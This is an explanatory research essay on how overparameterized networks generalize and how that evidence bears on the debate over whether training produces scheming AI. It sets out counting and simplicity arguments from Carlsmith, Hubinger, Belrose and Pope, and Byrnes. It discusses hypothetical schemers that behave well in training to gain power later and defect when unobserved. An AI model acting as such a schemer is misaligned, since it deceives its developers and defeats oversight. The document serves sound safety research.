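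In language models with 3 billion parameters, reinforcement learning improved mathematics, science and tool use while leaving scores on older tasks nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar gains only by losing older abilities. Training included no explicit penalty for moving away from the original model. In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues constructed labels that minimized divergence from the original model, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so forgetting depended on the final model rather than the algorithm that produced it.

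The size of the advantage is in dispute. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* reports that when developers choose settings with retention in mind, supervised fine-tuning forgets far less than earlier work had found. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning forgets less in language models, but in a simplified calculation, supervised fine-tuning could forget less if the original policy had a single peak instead of several. Staying close to the original policy preserves useful skills, but also any bad behavior that the reward doesn't penalize.

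### Why loss curves are smooth, and what they hide

Jeffares and van der Schaar suggest that regularization, including early stopping, explains why scaling curves for language models normally show no double-descent peak. A simpler reason in pretraining is that developers usually add data as they add parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, the training text contains about 58 bits of unpredictable information per parameter, while each parameter can store about 3.6 bits. This ratio is 16 to 1 at every model size, so scaling up this way never brings a model near the interpolation threshold. If the model makes only one pass through the data, every batch is also new to it, which leaves little opportunity to overfit.

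A smooth curve shows that prediction improves on average, and developers can use it to forecast that average for larger models, but it doesn't show which behaviours a model has learned. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using a model that has to share a limited number of internal features among several tasks. The paper proves that the best model of width *N* keeps the *N* features with the greatest utility, which is the task's frequency times the feature's strength.

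Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare task 5%, and each has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The rare task's strongest feature has a utility of 0.05, so it ranks fifth, behind four features of the common task.

| Width | Overall loss | Loss on the common task | Loss on the rare task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 1.64 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
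| 6 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.64 |

The model learned none of the rare task at width 4 and most of it at width 5, but this jump is not visible in the overall loss, which falls by about 0.06, then 0.05, then 0.04.

Huang and colleagues then tested this in real pretraining. They trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens, and mixed in two invented tasks, modular addition and comparing tokens by a hidden order, at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples of them were rare. These models also solved examples held back from training, so they had not just memorized the ones they saw.

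Small models failed partly because updates from ordinary text overwrote what they had learned about a rare task before it appeared again. These updates often overlapped with the direction that mattered for the rare task in the model with 20 million parameters, but were almost at right angles to it in the model with a billion. Bunching the same number of rare examples into less frequent batches also made learning harder. Huang and colleagues present this as one explanation among several, and they did not test larger models or models trained for unusually long.

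Extra capacity lets an overparameterized linear model fit the same data with smaller weights, whereas in pretraining it lets a language model learn things that a smaller model leaves out. These include rare patterns, whether or not developers want the model to learn them.

The loss is too coarse to reveal most of these differences. Suppose a behaviour affects one token in a million, and one model gives the right token there a probability of 0.9 while another gives it 0.0001. Their average losses differ by about 0.000009 nats, roughly 1/900 of the standard deviation between seeds in the experiment with 200 million tokens. Developers would need to test a model on inputs that call for that behaviour to find out which of the two they have.

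## How the results are used in the dispute over scheming

A schemer would do well in training on purpose, so we could not tell it apart from a model with the intended goal by its training loss. To judge how likely training is to produce a schemer, we need to know which models it tends to produce among those that perform about equally well. Both sides of the dispute over scheming therefore appeal to the evidence on overparameterized networks.

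### Counting the goals that would pass training

In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith asks which goals would lead a model to earn high reward in training. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins within each training episode. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do well, such as getting gold coins in the episode, getting something closely correlated with them, or getting the reward itself. A schemer's goal only has to extend beyond the episode. It could be to make as many paperclips or staples as possible over all time. If the schemer understands that it is in training and expects good behaviour now to bring it power later, it will collect the coins whichever such long-term goal it has.

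According to Carlsmith's strict counting argument, more possible schemers than non-schemers earn high reward, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith hesitates over this step because it treats training as a uniform choice among individual models. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the ratio is weak evidence of where he ate. The count may also neglect how strongly training selects. In Carlsmith's made-up example, there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every non-schemer-like goal, but each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of goals that remain. A hundred steps would then be enough to overcome the ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. This works only if something in training favours the non-schemer. If both kinds of model earn the same reward and the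 optimizer isn't otherwise biased towards either, extra steps won't separate them.

Carlsmith finds the "hazy" version of the counting argument more persuasive. In this version, many different goals could lead to scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training avoids schemers. Carlsmith calls this argument unprincipled and informal. *Summing up "Scheming AIs" (Section 5)* lists its conditions: advanced models pursue goals and understand their situation, a wide variety of goals would lead to scheming, and schemers perform close to optimally in training.

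### The same reasoning applied to overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* responded with a parody of the counting argument. In their parody, a network must compute a fairly specific function to generalize, whereas a network that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. More functions therefore overfit than generalize, so we should expect training to produce a network that overfits.

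Belrose and Pope take their example from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero et al., 2022), in which a small transformer learned to add two four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign a sum to every pair, a number with about 430 million digits. Requiring correct answers to the training problems shortens that number by only about 4,300 digits. On average, the remaining functions get one new problem in 19,999 right. Belrose and Pope found that the share of functions with more than 50% test accuracy was too small for standard software to compute. A rough calculation puts it near 10^(−185,000,000), yet networks trained on this task do generalize.

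The parody shows that training is not equally likely to produce every function that fits the data. Consistent with this, even small networks with random weights produce some functions much more often than others. An inability to express bad fits cannot explain the failed prediction, because researchers have deliberately trained networks to produce such fits.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility equal probability unless we have a reason not to. The rule's results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we consider only whether an event happens or doesn't, every event has a probability of 50%. They reject the hazy argument for the same reason, since we could equally say that there are "lots of ways" to overfit. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

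Rejecting one argument for expecting scheming does not by itself justify such a low figure. Belrose and Pope also offer some direct evidence against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it can misbehave without being caught. But language models already respond sharply to some small changes, such as an added "not", so a general preference for smooth functions may not do much to prevent scheming.

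Carlsmith replied that the parody leaves the hazy argument largely intact. Suppose Bob's city also has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and we learn that Bob went golfing. Guessing "cinema" was reasonable but wrong, and we learn little from that mistake about which restaurant Bob chose. To use the success of deep learning as evidence against scheming, we would need to identify some property that makes training prefer networks that generalize, then show that schemers lack it. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but schemers might be simple too.

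### Whether wider networks ever generalize worse

A uniform count also implies that larger networks should generalize worse, because they can express more functions that overfit. Belrose and Pope respond that wider networks usually generalize better and "never generalize worse" than narrow ones. In a footnote, they limit this claim to networks that use the maximal update parametrization (µP), which scales initial weights and learning rates so that networks of any width stay in the feature-learning regime.

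The evidence for µP doesn't show that increasing width never hurts test performance. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports that, with µP and fixed settings, *training* performance never got worse as width increased, but test performance could still decline. It also warns that settings meant to control overfitting do not carry over from small networks to large ones, because the right amount of regularization depends on the size of both the data set and the model. According to *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025), the theory of µP mainly describes training near initialization, when the number of effective steps is small compared with the width. Overfitting usually develops later in training.

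In several experiments described earlier, larger models did worse. Kim and colleagues' largest language model did worse than a smaller one under the usual weight decay, and Xue and colleagues saw test loss rise again at large widths when many labels were wrong. Neither group set out to test µP, so these results are not clean counterexamples. Kim and colleagues did tune the learning rate for each model size, but *Tensor Programs V* argues that tuning a single learning rate for all layers cannot replace µP, because some layers still learn too slowly.

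The addition experiment does not test the claim either, since it varied the number of training problems, from 144 to 1,008. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* criticizes earlier formulas for scaling curves because they cannot represent double descent. But the parody depends only on the weaker claim that wider networks *usually* generalize better. They do, and they would not if training chose uniformly among functions that fit the data.

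### Counting programs instead of functions

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the parody counts the wrong things, because a valid counting argument must count algorithms or settings of a network's weights. Such a count already favours simple solutions, as in the earlier example of random 20-bit programs.

For the addition problem, suppose a program that adds takes 1,000 bits. A program that memorizes the training set has to store 992 answers at about 14.3 bits each, or about 14,200 bits. Programs that add therefore outnumber those that memorize by more than 2^13,000 to 1. Memorizing programs can return anything on new problems, but this does not make them more common overall. Each new problem has 19,999 possible answers, but each specific answer appears in only one in 19,999 of the programs, so the two factors cancel.

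Belrose objected that neural networks do not search over programs of different lengths, because training adjusts the weights of a circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed in advance. Belrose argued that the analysis should start from the distribution from which developers draw the initial weights, and that reasoning from this distribution is not a counting argument because it does not assume indifference. Hubinger answered that one can easily restrict the analysis to algorithms of a fixed size, and that program length was only a convenient example of a measure that predicts generalization.

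Alex Turner, who repeated the parody in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), agrees that it is better to count weight settings than functions. But anyone making a counting argument for scheming would then have to estimate how much of the volume of weight space leads to schemers, and listing possible goals does not provide that estimate. Hubinger accepts that nobody understands weight space well enough to count this way effectively.

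Turner also doubts that Hubinger's own arguments were ever about weights. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argued that there was essentially one model with exactly the intended values and a huge number of schemers. Turner objects that even a single function corresponds to countless weight settings. According to a transcript quoted in the comments on Turner's essay, someone at the talk asked whether "model space" meant behaviour or weights, and Hubinger answered that it could mean either, because the match between them was "pretty close". In the small network studied by Valle Pérez and colleagues, the match was poor, because a typical simple function took up far more of weight space than a typical complex one.

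Hubinger's correction therefore answers the parody, but it also weakens the argument for scheming. Although more goals are clearly compatible with scheming than with honest good behaviour, nobody has shown that schemers take up more of weight space.

### When any goal fits the training data

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, defended Hubinger in a later exchange under Belrose and Pope's essay. Byrnes regards counting and simplicity as two views of one argument. A list of all possible goals is much longer than a list containing only helpfulness, and the same point can be put in terms of simplicity, because "the goal is" is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness". If the specification stops after "the goal is", the model's goal is whatever random bits come next.

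Byrnes thinks the argument can predict schemers without also predicting overfitting. Almost any long-term goal gives a schemer a reason to behave well in training, so random bits in its goal would not make it behave badly there, whereas random bits in a table of sums would produce wrong answers.

The size of the effect depends on what else a schemer needs. Suppose that specifying the intended goal takes 50 bits, and that any other setting of those bits produces a schemer. If everything else is equal, schemers are about 10^15 times as common as models with the intended goal. But a schemer also has to work out when to cooperate and when to defect. If that reasoning takes 60 extra bits to specify, schemers become about a thousand times less common than models with the intended goal. The conclusion depends on the difference between these two bit counts, and nobody has measured either one.

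Byrnes answers that anyone who asks about powerful AI has already assumed that it can plan and deceive, so the resources those abilities require should not count as evidence against schemers. That seems fair for the abilities themselves, but it is less clear for the habit of using them throughout training, which Carlsmith thinks might need parameters of its own. Byrnes also accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty, because a deceptive model has to track both the truth and its story, and that this is at least slight evidence against schemers.

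The figure of 50 bits comes from Carlsmith's estimate of how many bits a simpler goal could save. Any capable model must already represent ideas such as honesty and reward to understand its situation, so it needs extra bits only to make one of those ideas its goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to specify any one of them. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters.

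How much 50 bits matter depends on why training favours simplicity. If training returns each algorithm with a probability that halves for every extra bit, 50 bits change the odds by a factor of about 10^15. If simplicity matters only because it frees parameters that can be used to increase reward in other ways, the gain from 50 parameters is negligible. Carlsmith finds the second account more convincing, and concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals but that the advantage may be very small. If training very strongly favoured simple goals and "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, a model trained only to collect gold coins might end up with that goal instead. Carlsmith is sceptical of this, and the maze agents trained by Brown and Young give his doubts some support, since the agents' preferences reflected the targets they had met in training.

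Zack Davis, who began the exchange with Byrnes, asked what counting adds once we weight goals by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Davis also pointed out that training on a few levels with the coin moved had largely corrected the CoinRun agents, although countless strange rules also fitted those levels. Byrnes replied that CoinRun agents are nowhere near capable of scheming, and agreed that counting arguments provide negligible evidence if scheming by models that understand their situation is not a real possibility. Moving the coin exposes an agent that has only learned to go right, but it would not expose a competent schemer, which would fetch the coin wherever it was.

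All of this assumes that a model has something like a separate component for its goal, which could change while the rest of the model stayed the same. Belrose and Pope deny this. In their view, a network learns many habits suited to particular contexts, and a "goal" is only a convenient description of the resulting behaviour. They argue that a separate, reusable mechanism for pursuing goals would be inefficient, because it would have to keep information that is useless for the current task. If they are right, we cannot simply swap paperclips for staples as a model's goal, or assume that every goal we can list corresponds to an equally available model. Carlsmith answered that people sometimes act on explicit goals, as when someone buys a ticket to New York in order to go there, and that a capable AI might do the same.

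Test accuracy cannot settle this disagreement, because a network can generalize without working the way people expect. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found that transformers trained on addition learned the digits in the reverse of the human order. The same pattern appeared in models with about 10 million and 100 million parameters, and in a pretrained model with a billion parameters after fine-tuning.

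### Choosing what to count

Even a careful count needs a rule for how much weight each possibility gets. The standard illustration is Bertrand's paradox. Draw a random chord across a circle and ask whether it is longer than a side of the largest equilateral triangle that fits inside. The probability depends on what we choose uniformly:

| What we choose at random | Probability that the chord is longer |
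|---|---|
| Its two endpoints on the circle | 1/3 |
| Its distance from the centre | 1/2 |
| Its midpoint, anywhere in the disc | 1/4 |

To choose among these answers, we need to know how someone draws the chord. When the debate over counting arguments revived in 2026, critics made the same point about AI. A goal is a very compressed summary of a model, and a uniform distribution over such summaries can be quite different from the distribution of models that training produces.

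Defenders of counting replied that the exact choice of measure hardly matters, because under almost any reasonable measure only a tiny share of possible goals would be good for people. This argument relies on counting measures instead of goals, so the same question arises again. Most sets of DNA that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse might produce one without legs, but evolution has often produced legs because they are useful. Training also selects for useful behaviour, but a competent schemer would behave usefully in training, as would a model with the intended goal, so we can't assume that selection will favour the intended goal. The comparison with evolution shows that a small share of the possibilities need not mean a small probability, but we can't use it to work out what the probability is.

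### Larger networks and simpler solutions

Well before the parody, Hubinger had drawn a different lesson from overparameterization, arguing in *Inductive biases stick around* (2019) that larger models can be simpler than smaller ones. Beyond the interpolation threshold, every model fits the training data exactly, so larger models can generalize better only because they better satisfy the criteria by which training selects among exact fits. If those criteria roughly amount to simplicity, the larger models must be simpler.

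Added capacity would then strengthen the bias toward compact solutions. Hubinger considers this grounds for concern because it might make larger networks more likely to become mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves search for actions that score well on some internal objective. Such a search could replace a long list of separate learned rules with one compact procedure, and its objective might not be the one the developers intended.

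In 2024, Hubinger restated the claim in terms of computation. A larger network can express algorithms that need more steps, so speed matters less and simplicity matters more in determining which algorithm training selects. On this account, increasing a network's size would also weaken one of the pressures against scheming, since deception requires extra computation.

One commenter on the 2019 post objected that double descent appears only when people train for far longer than necessary, and that early stopping removes it. The experiments described earlier show that the objection is mostly right about the peak. However, the claim depends on networks continuing to improve as they grow beyond the size needed to fit the data exactly, which Neyshabur and colleagues observed without a peak.

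A more serious problem is that a larger model can generalize better without being simpler in Hubinger's sense. Extra features can reduce the damage from fitting noise, and extra width can reduce the variation between seeds, without shortening the learned function's description. The effective number of parameters that Curth and colleagues measured can also fall without shortening that description, because it does not measure program length.

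Another commenter similarly distinguished smoothness from having a short description. A square wave has abrupt jumps but is quick to describe, while a gentle curve with thousands of random bends is smooth but takes a long time to describe. Penalizing large weights makes a model smoother without shortening its description, and storing each weight with fewer bits shortens the description without making the model smoother. If training mainly favours smooth functions, we have no particular reason to expect it to find a compact search procedure. The functions that training finds and the functions that contain a search might both be compressible and still be different functions.

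A procedure with short code may not be simple for a network, either. The code for a search is short because a computer can run the same few lines many times. In a basic feedforward network, each weight acts only once on each input, so every round of the search needs its own weights, and the network would have to learn the procedure separately for each round. A transformer has much the same limitation while processing a single token. This objection is weaker for models that write out their reasoning, since they apply the same weights again at every token and can read their earlier steps.

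Hubinger also limited the claim to models with zero training error, and accepted that larger models can be more complex before they reach that point. The claim therefore does not cover the pretraining of language models, but it could apply to fine-tuning on small data sets. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning favours a harmful solution with a smaller norm, but this happens in models of many sizes, so it is not evidence that the preference strengthens with scale.

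### Simple solutions that are still wrong

A preference for simplicity can work against the intended solution even when the data favour that solution. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain this with a result from singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian inference in models where many weight settings compute the same function. They compare a simple but misaligned solution with a more complex, aligned one that has a slightly lower loss. With *n* training examples, Bayesian inference prefers the simple solution roughly as long as

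*n* / ln *n* < (difference in complexity) / (difference in loss).

Complexity here is measured by the local learning coefficient, which is lower for solutions in broader basins of the loss. If the simpler solution's complexity is lower by 10 but its loss is higher by 0.001 per example, it is favored until there are about 117,000 examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think human values may involve so many exceptions and fine distinctions that a shortcut which works on most training inputs could be considerably simpler.

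The formula describes Bayesian inference, and gradient descent may behave differently. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that the two can be alike, citing an experiment in which transformers first approached a simpler solution and later moved to a more complex one. But in that experiment the simpler solution generalized, while the more complex one memorized. The result supports the idea that training can favour simplicity early on, but not that the simple solution is usually the dangerous one.

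If a shortcut makes occasional mistakes in training, enough data will eventually lead inference to favour the intended model, because the shortcut's higher loss counts against it with every example. A perfect schemer makes no such mistakes. If its loss equals that of the intended model, the right-hand side of the formula is infinite, and inference favours the simpler solution however many examples there are. More data of the same kind strengthens this preference. With a complexity difference of 10, doubling the number of examples multiplies the odds in favour of the simpler solution by about a thousand. This helps developers if the intended model is simpler, but nobody has yet measured the complexity of either model.
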